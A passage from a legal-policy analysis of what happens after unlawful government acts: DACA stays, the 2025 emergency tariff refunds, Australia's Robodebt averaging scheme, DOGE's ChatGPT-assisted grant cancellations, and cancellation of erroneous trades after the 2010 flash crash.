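In July 2021 he gave final judgment against DACA because the government had skipped public comment and because the program conflicted with the immigration statutes. He vacated Napolitano's memo but suspended that order for the nearly 650,000 people already enrolled, who could keep renewing. The government could accept new applications but not approve them. TRT World's *US federal judge rules DACA unlawful, blocks new applicants* describes a brother and sister from the Philippines who had applied as soon as they could. The brother was approved a couple of weeks before the ruling, but the sister had still not been approved when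 it came. Legit.ng's *US Approves over 76,000 Work Permits for DACA Recipients, Releases Figures* reports that 101,875 people were waiting for a first DACA work permit by June 2026.

The Biden administration reissued DACA as a formal regulation in 2022, after public comment, which left only the objection that it conflicted with immigration statutes. On January 17, 2025, the Fifth Circuit held that this conflict made DACA unlawful, because Congress had specified which classes of immigrants may be lawfully present and DACA recipients were not among them.

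The judges then limited the effect of their ruling in three ways:

1. They struck the work permits and other benefits but kept forbearance, the alternative that Duke had failed to consider. The regulation had a clause under which each part could survive without the other.
2. They confined the order to Texas, the only state that had proved an injury.
3. They kept the stay for existing recipients while the case continues.

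A party that wants a stay normally has to show that it will probably win, and the government had just lost. The judges still kept the stay, citing the seriousness of the legal question, their earlier decision to keep it, and the "immense reliance interests" that DACA had created.

Once Hanen puts this ruling into effect, Texas's roughly 82,000 recipients could lose their work permits and keep only their protection from deportation. DACA should go into full effect in the other 49 states, according to *What did the Fifth Circuit say in its decision?* (2025) by MALDEF, which represents recipients in the case. As of November 2026, Hanen had not issued his order. Texas's next attorney general, Nathan Johnson, takes office in January 2027 and has not said whether he will continue the case, according to The National Law Review's *DACA Update*.

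In the meantime, DACA is shrinking because renewals are slow. The second Trump administration has not rescinded the program, so it has made no decision that a court could set aside for ignoring recipients' reliance on it. Officials attribute the delays to stricter security checks, and they reject only about 1 percent of renewals. A recipient can sue over an unreasonable delay but may lose their job before a judge rules.

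### Keeping an unlawful rule in force

Courts could leave an unlawful government rule in force long before DACA. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), Allied-Signal, a uranium processor, challenged the annual fees the Commission charged it. The Commission had exempted universities partly because they could not pass the cost on to customers. Allied-Signal said foreign competition put it in the same position, and the Commission had not adequately explained why it treated the company differently.

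The federal appeals court in Washington sent the fee rule back for a better explanation but did not vacate it. Its test has two parts:

1. how serious the rule's defects are, and so how much doubt there is that the agency chose correctly;
2. how much disruption it would cause to cancel a rule that the agency may later restore.

The Commission might well have been able to justify the difference. If the court had vacated the rule, the Commission would have had to refund fees it probably could not have collected again.

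The *Allied-Signal* test makes sense when an agency has explained a rule inadequately, because canceling a rule that the agency will reissue in a year helps few people. The Fifth Circuit applies the test more strictly, requiring both a serious possibility that the agency can fix the defect and disruptive consequences from vacatur. DACA failed the first requirement because no explanation could cure a conflict with a statute. The court therefore upheld the vacatur, but its stay gave existing recipients much the same protection that *Allied-Signal* would have given them.

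Critics object that an agency has little reason to replace an unlawful rule quickly once a court has let it keep the rule. In 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington found a regulation on power plant pollution unlawful, but left it in force because some reduction in pollution was better than none. Its replacement did not take effect until 2015. The stay for DACA recipients has been in place since July 2021.

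The Supreme Court may soon limit vacatur. In a case about deportations to third countries, it has agreed to decide whether an immigration statute lets judges vacate policies of this kind, and it is due to hear argument in December 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026). The Fifth Circuit rejected the government's objection under the same statute in the DACA case. If the justices accept that objection, Texas could lose part of its victory.

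### Land that New York bought from the Oneidas

A claim can also fail because too much time has passed, even when the original act was unlawful and the injured party never accepted it. A treaty of 1788 reserved about 300,000 acres in central New York for the Oneida Indian Nation. From 1790 federal law forbade buying tribal land without the national government's consent, but New York bought much of the reservation without that consent and resold it to settlers. In 1997 and 1998 the Oneidas bought back several parcels in the city of Sherrill and refused to pay property tax on them, arguing that the land was again under tribal sovereignty.

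The Supreme Court ruled against the tribe by eight votes to one in *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the tribe had waited too long to reclaim control, though she did not defend the old sales. Non-Indians had lived in the area and governed it for two centuries, she reasoned, and letting the tribe remove land from local taxation and regulation parcel by parcel would upset their settled expectations. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that only Congress could end the tribe's tax immunity.

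The Oneidas had not simply neglected their rights, since they had petitioned the federal government for help and the Supreme Court did not confirm until 1974 that federal courts could hear such claims. In 1985 the Court let the tribe recover damages for one of the illegal purchases, and Ginsburg's opinion in *Sherrill* did not disturb that ruling. But a few months after *Sherrill*, an appeals court used her reasoning to throw out a judgment of about $248 million that another tribe, the Cayugas, had won against defendants including New York State, which had itself bought the Cayugas' land.

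### Who gains when the act stands

Defenders of these rules usually say they protect people who did nothing wrong. DACA recipients came as children, gave the government their addresses and fingerprints, and did what it asked of them. Homeowners in Sherrill were not the people who bought the land from the Oneidas in breach of federal law. Both groups have a better claim to protection than the investors in Serta's bankruptcy plan, who knew about the appeal and chose to close anyway.

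The defense is persuasive about who would be hurt, but accepting it can still let an official who acted unlawfully get what he wanted. The Obama administration wanted to protect these immigrants, and fourteen years later most of those who remain enrolled can still work. It failed with DAPA, largely because Texas sued before anyone had enrolled. An administration that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to enroll people quickly.

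Courts can weaken that incentive by protecting the people already enrolled and closing the program to new applicants so the group stops growing, as Hanen did. This is hard on people such as the sister from the Philippines, who were as deserving as those approved a few weeks earlier. In the Cayuga case, reliance was a good reason not to disturb the homeowners, but the court could have left them all in place and still made New York State pay, since the state had made the illegal purchases.

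### What Congress can ratify or undo

Congress can usually approve an unlawful act afterward if it could have authorized the act beforehand. It cannot ratify something that the Constitution forbids it to authorize. In the early 1900s the Supreme Court held that the government had acted without authority when it collected duties on American goods shipped to the Philippines. Congress ratified the collections in 1906. The next year, in *United States v. Heinszen*, the Court upheld the ratification, and importers who had sued for refunds lost their claims.

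Congress has more difficulty undoing a completed act. The Constitution bars it from punishing people for conduct that was not a crime at the time, from taking property without compensation, and from reopening final court judgments. Even when Congress has the power to change the consequences of past conduct, judges presume that it did not mean to.

The leading case is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf left her job at a Texas factory after a coworker sexually harassed her. The law at the time did not let her recover damages. Congress changed it while her appeal was pending, but the Supreme Court held that the new damages were not available for harassment from before the change. A court first asks whether Congress clearly stated that a law applies to past events. If not, the court asks whether applying it to them would take away rights people had when they acted, increase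 their liability for past conduct, or add new duties to completed transactions. If it would, the court applies the law only to the future.

Congress can overcome the presumption with clear language. Also in 1994, the Court upheld a retroactive tax change against Jerry Carlton, an executor who had bought and resold shares solely to claim a deduction. Congress had closed the loophole a year later, and Carlton lost the deduction even though he had relied on the old law. In *Landgraf* itself, the Court recognized that a retroactive law may properly stop people from rushing to act just before a new statute passes.

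The presumption would matter little for DACA if Congress canceled work permits from some future date, because that would not penalize anyone for past work. Either side would have more trouble finding the votes. In 2019 and 2021, the House passed bills to give DACA recipients permanent status, but they stalled in the Senate, according to Uno TV's *Dreamers en Texas*. IANS's *US HR 1589 offers 10-year conditional residency to Indian H-1B workers' children* reports that, as of November 18, 2026, a petition to force a House vote on the current version had 217 of the 218 signatures it needed. If nobody else signs before this Congress ends in January, supporters will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will still need Republican votes in the Senate.

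## Refunding the emergency tariffs of 2025

The importers in *Heinszen* lost their refunds because Congress had ratified the duties they paid. Congress has not ratified the tariffs that President Trump imposed under emergency powers in 2025, and the government owes importers about $166 billion. Judges seldom treat a loss of money as irreparable, and the conditions for repayment are very favorable here. The government can pay, it has a record of each payment, and nobody had come to depend on the duties as DACA recipients had on their work permits.

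### A year of collection

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. No president had used it to impose tariffs until February 2025, when Donald Trump ordered duties of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods, citing drug trafficking. In April he cited trade deficits and added duties of at least 10 percent on goods from most of the world. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent that month.

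Five small businesses and 12 states sued in the U.S. Court of International Trade, which has exclusive jurisdiction over tariff disputes. On May 28, 2025, the trade court ruled the tariffs unlawful and ordered the government to stop collecting them from anyone. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the trade court, suspended that order the next day and in June extended the suspension until the appeal was decided. In August it agreed that the tariffs were unlawful, but the government kept collecting them while it took the case to the Supreme Court.

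On February 20, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. The majority did not address refunds. *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (Howe, 2026) reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in dissent that the government might have to refund billions of dollars to importers, some of whom had already passed the cost on. By the time of the decision, the government had collected the duties for almost nine months after the trade court first ruled against them.

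### What the government promised

When the government asked for the stay in May 2025, it told the Federal Circuit that it "will issue refunds to plaintiffs", with interest, if it lost. Liberty Justice Center's *Plaintiffs’ Response to Order to Show Cause* (2026), a brief for the five businesses, quotes the promise and says the government repeated it. The promise helped the government's case for a stay, because importers who would get their money back with interest seemed to have little to lose.

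That September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged the Supreme Court to rule quickly. He said in a declaration that if the justices waited until mid-2026, the government might have to unwind as much as $1 trillion in tariffs, causing significant disruption. The government did not withdraw its promise, but it kept collecting tariffs that it expected to have trouble refunding.

In December, importers asked the trade court to stop Customs and Border Protection from making their duties final before the Supreme Court ruled. The trade court refused, citing the government's statement that it would not oppose refunds if the tariffs proved unlawful.

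After losing in the Supreme Court, the government argued that once a duty is final, Customs cannot reopen it without a court order, and that a court can issue such an order only for an importer who has sued. The government did not claim a right to keep the money.

The government's May 2025 promise of refunds covered only "plaintiffs", the few importers who were in court, so the government can say it has kept its word. But the stay suspended an order that protected every importer, which let the government collect from about 330,000 of them. A judge who grants a stay because the money is refundable should require the government to promise refunds to everyone who will have to pay in the meantime.

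### When a duty becomes final

An importer deposits an estimated duty when goods arrive. Customs later "liquidates" the entry by setting the final duty and closing the account, usually about 314 days after arrival, though some entries liquidate much sooner. The National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds* (2026) explains that after liquidation, Customs generally has 90 days to change the figure on its own, and the importer has 180 days to protest.

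The first of these tariffs took effect on February 4, 2025. For Chinese goods that arrived that day, Customs would on its usual schedule have liquidated the entry in mid-December, two months before the Supreme Court ruled. Its 90 days to correct the charge on its own would have ended in mid-March 2026, about five weeks before it opened its refund system, and the importer's time to protest would have ended in June. An importer who relied on the government to correct the charge could therefore find that it had become final, although the money was still easy to trace and return.

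The five businesses deny that any deadline bars refunds. They argue that the 180-day rule makes only Customs' own decisions final, whereas they had challenged the president's orders. They also cite *Shinyei*, a 2004 case in which the Federal Circuit refused to treat a statute's silence about reopening an entry as a ban on doing so. The government reads the 90-day limit as ending Customs' power to act alone.

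### Relief for importers who had not sued

On March 4, 2026, Judge Richard Eaton of the trade court ruled in a case brought by the engine-filter maker Atmus Filtration. He directed Customs to liquidate "any and all unliquidated entries" without the emergency duties and to recalculate entries whose liquidation was not yet final, according to Alston & Bird's *CIT Orders Refunds of IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). The order applied to all importers of record, the parties legally responsible for the duty, whether or not they had sued. The next day he amended the order to cover all IEEPA duties, including any that the Supreme Court had not specifically discussed.

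Eaton first required immediate compliance, then suspended that requirement so Customs could build a refund system, as Donahue's *Current State of Play On Tariff Refunds* (2026) recounts. He later extended the relief to entries whose liquidation was already final. On April 17 he issued the broad injunction that the government has appealed.

The government's main objection is based on *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a dispute over an executive order that denied citizenship to some children born in the United States. The Supreme Court held that federal district courts generally cannot issue injunctions to protect people outside the lawsuit. The Court reasoned that their power to issue injunctions comes from the Judiciary Act of 1789 and extends only to giving the plaintiffs complete relief, though others may benefit incidentally.

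Eaton was to hear every tariff refund case. He thought that making each importer sue would "thwart the efficient administration of justice", as quoted in Briefly's *Forthwith, Part II*. That is a good practical reason for a single order, but it does not establish that he had the power to issue one.

The businesses argue that this power comes from a later statute that lets the trade court grant any appropriate relief in a civil case. The government answers that another section gives the court only the powers of a district court, and that *CASA* limits those powers. The businesses also point out that the Constitution requires duties to be uniform throughout the country. If only those who sued got refunds, everyone else would in effect have paid a higher tariff on the same goods.

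Their final argument is that they can be made whole only if all importers get refunds, because they also bought goods from suppliers who had raised prices to cover the tariffs. This goes too far, because almost anyone harmed by a national policy could use the same reasoning to demand relief for the whole country. Refunding a supplier also does not return what its customers overpaid. The statutory argument is stronger, since *CASA* was explicitly about the 1789 Act.

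A class action may make it unnecessary to resolve the dispute, because *CASA* did not stop courts from protecting a properly certified class. On October 8, 2026, in *Freestyle World v. United States*, Eaton certified a class of importers who had not filed their own suits. It was the second class the trade court had ever certified, according to Money Talks News' *Importers Have Been Refunded Most of $166 Billion in Unlawful Tariffs*. The case also pauses the two-year deadline for suing, which would otherwise have expired for some class members starting in February 2027.

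### How much the government has paid back

Customs told Eaton on March 6 that it needed 45 days to build the refund system, and opened it on April 20, exactly 45 days later. The first payments went out around May 11. The government had refunded about $20 billion by early June. The total reached $81 billion by mid-July, according to China Daily's *US government refunds $81b in illegal tariffs* (2026), and $100 billion by July 31, according to Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). Mondaq's *Relief In Sight* (2026) reports a total of about $126 billion by early October.

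This is fast for a program covering 53 million entries, but the figures slightly overstate progress because they include interest, while the $166 billion total counts only the duties. Payments have also slowed. By November 5 Customs had approved $128.4 billion and sent it to the Treasury for payment, according to *Zollrückerstattung* (2026), an article on a German investors' website. That was only about $2 billion more than a month before, and some of the approved money may not have reached importers yet.

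The remaining entries are harder to refund. Importers had to file a declaration to get a refund, and many small businesses did not. Others ran into technical errors or had used a larger company as importer of record, as Rogelberg (2026) explains in *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*. About 18,000 refunds worth $737 million were pending because the Treasury lacked the recipients' bank details, according to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

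Entries whose liquidation is final are the largest problem. In July Eaton ordered Customs to reopen them for the plaintiffs in about 3,700 cases, and importers covered by such orders could begin claiming refunds on October 6. But fewer than 7,000 of the 330,000 importers have sued. Eaton estimated that about $30 billion could stay in the Treasury if the rest got no relief.

On November 10 the lawyers for the class asked the judge to order refunds for all its members without individual lawsuits. The government had until December 9 to respond. Its appeal against the April injunction was still pending in late November. The government says it will obey orders in favor of importers who sue, and it contests only the refund of final duties to importers who have not sued, according to the National Law Review's *IEEPA Refund Litigation Continues as Importers Consider Individual CIT Filings* (2026).

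An importer had to deal with the duty before its goods could be released, but it gets the money back only if it applies, and in some cases only if it sues. Large companies with customs lawyers can do this easily, but for a shop that paid a few hundred dollars in duty, a lawsuit may cost more than the refund.

### A shipment of lamps

Even a full refund goes only to the importer of record. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company imports 1,000 lamps at $50 each and pays a 20 percent emergency tariff, or $10,000. Without the tariff, it would have imported 1,100 lamps and sold them to a shop for $80 each, and the shop would have charged $120. Because of the tariff, the importer charges $86 and the shop charges $124, so 100 customers decide not to buy.

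| | Share of the duty | Profit lost on 100 unsold lamps | Refund | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importer | −$4,000 | −$3,000 | +$10,000 | +$3,000 |
| Shop | −$2,000 | −$4,000 | 0 | −$6,000 |
| Customers | −$4,000 | 0 | 0 | −$4,000 |
| Total | −$10,000 | −$7,000 | +$10,000 | −$7,000 |

The government has returned all of the duty, and the importer is now better off than it would have been without the tariff. The shop and its customers have recovered nothing. The missing $7,000 is profit on sales that never took place, which no refund of duties can replace. The importer's windfall depends on how much of the tariff it passed on. If it had been unable to raise its price, it would have absorbed the whole duty, and the refund would have matched its loss on the duty.

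The customers' share in the example is close to an estimate from Harvard's Pricing Lab, which found that consumers had absorbed up to 43 percent of the tariff burden after seven months (Moran 2026, *Corporate America Is Raking In Billions In Trump Tariff Refunds*). Walmart has received about $2.9 billion in refunds. Home Depot recovered $730 million and used most of it to offset the cost of its merchandise, which helped its profit margins.

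FedEx and UPS, which mostly paid duties on behalf of particular customers, say they are passing the refunds on to those customers. This is much harder for a retailer that included the tariff in its prices. Costco and Walmart have promised lower prices instead, which will help the people who shop there now, whether or not they paid the higher prices in 2025.

Shoppers have sued Costco, Amazon and other retailers for a share of the refunds. The retailers answer that customers agreed to the posted price and received the goods, and that no law entitles customers to part of a later refund. Retailers can also argue that they absorbed some of the tariffs. A court could probably estimate an average overcharge, but dividing it among millions of purchases would be expensive, and many customers have agreed to terms that rule out class actions.

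A business that failed because of the tariffs is in a worse position. If the shop in the example closed in the summer of 2025, it has no claim for a refund because it never paid the duty. If the importer closed, its refund would probably go to its creditors. Interest on a refund compensates for the delay but not for lost customers or dismissed employees. A lawsuit over those losses would probably fail because the government has immunity. The trade court's May 2025 order would have prevented many of these losses if it had remained in force.

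### The tariffs that followed

After the Supreme Court's ruling, Trump imposed a 10 percent worldwide tariff under a different statute, which limits such tariffs to 150 days. The trade court ruled on May 7, 2026, that this tariff was also unlawful, and the Federal Circuit again stayed the ruling during the appeal. The tariff expired in July before the appeal was decided, according to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* (2026). Importers' refund claims should keep the case from becoming moot.

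Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) reports that on November 25 the administration proposed tariffs on 14 economies that would largely recreate the ones the Supreme Court struck down. The administration now relies on a statute that requires an investigation, public comment and a hearing, so this time importers can object before they have to pay.

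## Australia's automated welfare debts (Robodebt)

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits. Unlike the importers who paid President Trump's emergency tariffs, many of them could not tell how the government had arrived at the amount. According to Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. (Amounts in this section are in Australian dollars unless marked otherwise.) Tribunals rejected the method for calculating the debts many times during those years, but the scheme was already ending when a court first made orders against it.

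### How averaging created a debt

Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, bases many payments on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their own earnings. Employers also report earnings to the tax office, but for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, Centrelink asked the person to explain the difference. Centrelink then raised a debt against anyone who did not supply enough information.

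Suppose, using invented numbers, that a waitress earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. The restaurant then closes, and she earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports this and receives the full benefit of $500 a fortnight. The rules reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. She earned $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

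| Each fortnight out of work | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she is entitled to | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit she receives | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $5,850, and a 10 percent penalty raises it to $6,435. She owes nothing. The debt arises only because averaging moved half her wages into months when she had no job. Averaging would have given the right answer only if she had earned about the same every fortnight. Murphy thought senior officials and ministers should have seen the problem, because many people on benefits have casual or irregular work.

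A mismatch between tax and benefit records is a fair reason to ask questions, since some people underreport their earnings. Before automation, Centrelink staff looked into each mismatch, often by asking the employer for pay records, and completed about 20,000 cases a year. The new system removed most of that checking and left recipients to find payslips that could be several years old. By late 2016, Centrelink was sending about 20,000 notices a week.

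Some people could not respond because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Centrelink treated their silence much like an admission. It then collected the money by reducing their current benefits, taking their tax refunds or drawing on their bank accounts.

### Rulings that covered one person at a time

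People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reconsidered government decisions more cheaply than a court. Justice Beach (2026) recounts in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that tribunal members rejected averaging in many cases. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, rejected it several times in 2017. The government had also received legal advice that it could not lawfully use averaging this way. Beach wrote that the illegality was clear by 2017 at the latest, more than two years before the scheme ended.

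The decisions came from the tribunal's first tier, which heard cases in private and did not publish its reasons. Each decision settled one person's debt. The department responsible for Centrelink could have appealed to the second tier, which published its decisions. Either side could then have taken the legal question to the Federal Court, whose ruling would have bound the government in later cases. The department did not appeal, and the people who had won had no reason to.

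When the department accepted a defeat, it lost a single debt, about $4,000 on average, whereas an appeal would have put the whole scheme at risk. The short-lived railroad order in *Southern Pacific* nearly escaped review because it expired, but these cases escaped review because the department preferred to accept its losses rather than appeal.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, recommended that officials identify tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions and report them to senior staff, and that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions. These changes would make it harder for officials to claim they did not know about a problem, and would help other debtors find arguments that had already succeeded. But a department could still lose repeatedly without changing its practice. A stricter rule could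 require it to appeal or stop the practice after several defeats on the same point.

### Masterton and Amato

Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne nurse with a debt of about $4,000, challenged averaging in the Federal Court in February 2019. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, represented her. On March 27 the government received advice that she had good prospects of showing that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. The advice became public only through the Royal Commission, according to Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*, which records a later answer in Parliament.

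The government recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, and its lawyers then disputed whether the court had anything left to decide. According to a parliamentary answer, officials reduced debts to zero in 76 other cases after people went to court. That number came from a political opponent of the government that ran Robodebt, so it deserves some caution.

Victoria Legal Aid also sued on behalf of Deanna Amato, a 34-year-old local government employee. Centrelink had sent letters to her old address. When it received no reply, it calculated a debt of $2,754 by averaging her income and adding a penalty fee, according to Victoria Legal Aid. Amato learned of the debt in January 2019, after Centrelink had taken her entire tax refund of $1,709. That September, while her case was under way, Centrelink recalculated her debt as $1.48, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

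Her case continued anyway. The government had taken her money and held it for months, so she could claim interest even if it canceled the debt, which probably made the case harder to dismiss as pointless. By then the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, had concluded that averaging alone could not prove a debt.

Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019) reports that the government announced it would stop raising debts based only on averages about a week before the court's orders. The Canberra Times' *irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reports that the government wrote to the court on the Monday of the week before the hearing, conceding that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of Amato's refund were unlawful.

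Justice Davies made orders to that effect on November 27, 2019, with both sides' consent. The government agreed to pay Amato's legal fees and $92 in interest. It had announced the change before the orders were made, although people often credit the orders with ending Robodebt. The approaching hearing probably influenced both the announcement and the concession.

### Conceding a test case

Centrelink should cancel a debt as soon as it discovers that the person owes nothing, and someone who has received everything she asked for does not usually need a judge. But officials canceled Masterton's debt while continuing to use the same method on other people.

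The American rule on voluntary cessation would have helped only a little, because the government could have promised never to bill Masterton this way again and continued to bill the other recipients as before.

American companies have tried a similar tactic against class actions by offering the named plaintiff full payment before a judge can certify the class. Jose Gomez, who had received an unwanted Navy recruiting text, turned down such an offer. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the refused offer did not make his case moot. The Court left open whether a case would become moot if the defendant deposited the full amount for the plaintiff. Centrelink had an easier option because it could cancel a debt without the debtor's agreement.

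A class action makes this tactic much more expensive, since the defendant would have to satisfy thousands of people. The law firm Gordon Legal filed one over Robodebt on November 19, 2019. In June 2021 Murphy declared debts invalid if officials had relied only on averaged tax data, with no other evidence that the person had earned a steady income. His declaration covered the whole group, whereas the Amato orders had dealt with one woman's debt.

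### Refunds and two settlements

In 2020 the government decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging, and it agreed to refund what people had paid. The first class action settlement, which Murphy approved in 2021, added about $112 million. That was an average of less than $300 for each of the 381,000 people from whom the government had collected money.

Murphy thought the plaintiffs could prove that officials should have known better, but he saw little evidence that officials had actually known the system was unlawful. He wrote that, given a choice between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up.

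The Royal Commission then found new evidence about what officials had known. In September 2024 Gordon Legal began an appeal to have the first settlement set aside so the group could bring new claims. These later included misfeasance in public office, a wrong that officials commit when they knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers and harm someone.

The government settled again in September 2025. It agreed to pay up to $548.5 million, which the Federal Court of Australia (2025) set out in a notice to the group:

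| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation | $475 million |
| Legal costs | Up to $13.5 million |
| Running the settlement | Up to $60 million |

Beach approved the deal on June 23, 2026. A settlement normally ends a dispute permanently, because the defendant pays in return for a promise not to be sued again over the same events. Beach could set aside the 2021 orders without difficulty because both sides agreed, and the government promised not to reclaim what it had already paid. The ministers who agreed to this were from the Labor Party, which was in opposition while Robodebt ran. Without the Royal Commission, the first settlement would very likely have stood.

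About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the compensation (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). Beach awarded $35 million of it to the company that financed the litigation, and the rest would average about $3,500 per person if everyone who registered qualifies. The company has appealed over its payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September 2026 the government was preparing a bill to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits (AAP, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Without the income-test exemption, the compensation could reduce recipients' current welfare payments.

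The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about $2.4 billion. This includes the entire $1.76 billion the government had claimed, of which it had collected less than half. For most of the uncollected amount, redress meant that the government stopped asking for money people had never owed.

### What repayment could not reach

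Holmes concluded that the scheme had "traumatised" people "on the off-chance they might owe money", as Albanese quotes her in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Her inquiry linked at least three known suicides to the scheme, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. Felicity Button, one of the lead plaintiffs, told reporters that others had gone through divorce or bankruptcy.

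The 2026 settlement allows claims by people who developed a psychiatric illness because a group member had died. Beach extended the case to include them because of the many documented deaths connected with a Robodebt. He wrote that no amount of money could be adequate for the suffering the scheme had caused.

Pausing collection earlier would have prevented some of this harm. The Royal Commission recommended that Centrelink's parent agency, Services Australia, stop collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows collection to continue. This would work much like a stay, except that the debtor would not have to persuade a judge to grant it. It would not have protected Amato's tax refund, because she could not dispute a debt she had never heard of. Protecting her would have required a rule that officials must reach a person before taking their money.

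### The humanities grants

American officials also relied on software for mass decisions in 2025, when two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, used ChatGPT to sort grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that they asked whether a project related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion, but did not define the term. That April the government canceled more than 1,400 grants worth over US$100 million. In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First and Fifth Amendments and that DOGE had no authority to make them (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2026). Government lawyers had argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, but she replied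 that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) notes that she ordered the government to withdraw its termination letters and barred it from spending the grant money on anything else. As with Robodebt, the officials had a record of every decision and the money was still available. But the order came 13 months after the cancellations, and it did not require the government to pay the grants immediately.

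## Automated trades that were cancelled and trades that stood

A faulty trading program can do damage much faster than Robodebt did, because it can send millions of orders in less than an hour. Stock exchanges therefore have their own officials who can cancel trades the same day without going to court.

When an investor orders shares, a broker's computer sends the order to an exchange, whose computer matches it with someone else's order to sell. This match, called execution, takes a fraction of a second and creates a binding contract. The shares and the money change hands later, at settlement, and until then a clearing house guarantees both sides of the trade. In the United States, settlement now comes one business day after the trade, but in 2010 and 2012 it came after three. An exchange that cancels a trade before settlement only has to correct its records, because nobody has delivered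 anything. Traders may already have made other deals that depend on the cancelled trade, however, and that is a harder problem.

### Who can cancel, and when

American exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price was too far from the market price. Under an older rule that one exchange filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, a party had to ask within 30 minutes of the execution and explain why the trade was an obvious error. The exchange would notify the other party, generally within another 30 minutes. If the order had come through a different exchange, the deadline for asking could be extended to 60 minutes. Officials can also review trades on their own initiative.

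They usually compare the price with the last sale before the disputed trade. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, the rule that the brokerage industry's self-regulator uses for trades made off the exchanges, sets these minimum distances:

| Type of trade | Normal hours | Outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|
| Share price up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
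| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| Event involving 5 to 19 securities | 10% | 10% |
| Event involving 20 or more securities | 30% | 30% |

If a share last sold for $60, for example, officials could cancel a sale at $58.20 or less. When many stocks move at once, the price must be much further from the last sale before officials can cancel, partly because a broad fall is more likely to reflect real selling and because canceling those trades would disturb far more people.

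### Twenty minutes on May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share indexes that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 or 6 percent in minutes, then recovered almost as fast. These figures come from the official report, whose summary appears in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the fall largely to one investment company's program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The program's selling rate depended on trading volume, regardless of price. Volume rose as other firms' programs traded the contracts back and forth, so the program sold faster.

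After many buyers withdrew, some orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40 each, sold for a cent each.

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel them. Many more trades at very low prices stood.

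The cutoff could be harsh. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a share was worth $40 at 2:40. An investor who sold at $15 got her shares back, while one who sold at $17 did not. Buyers could lose money too. A trader who bought 1,000 shares at $15 and resold them at $30 a few minutes later thought he had made $15,000. The exchanges canceled his purchase but not his sale, which was only 25 percent below the 2:40 price. He now owed 1,000 shares he did not have, and if he had to buy them at $39, he lost $9,000.

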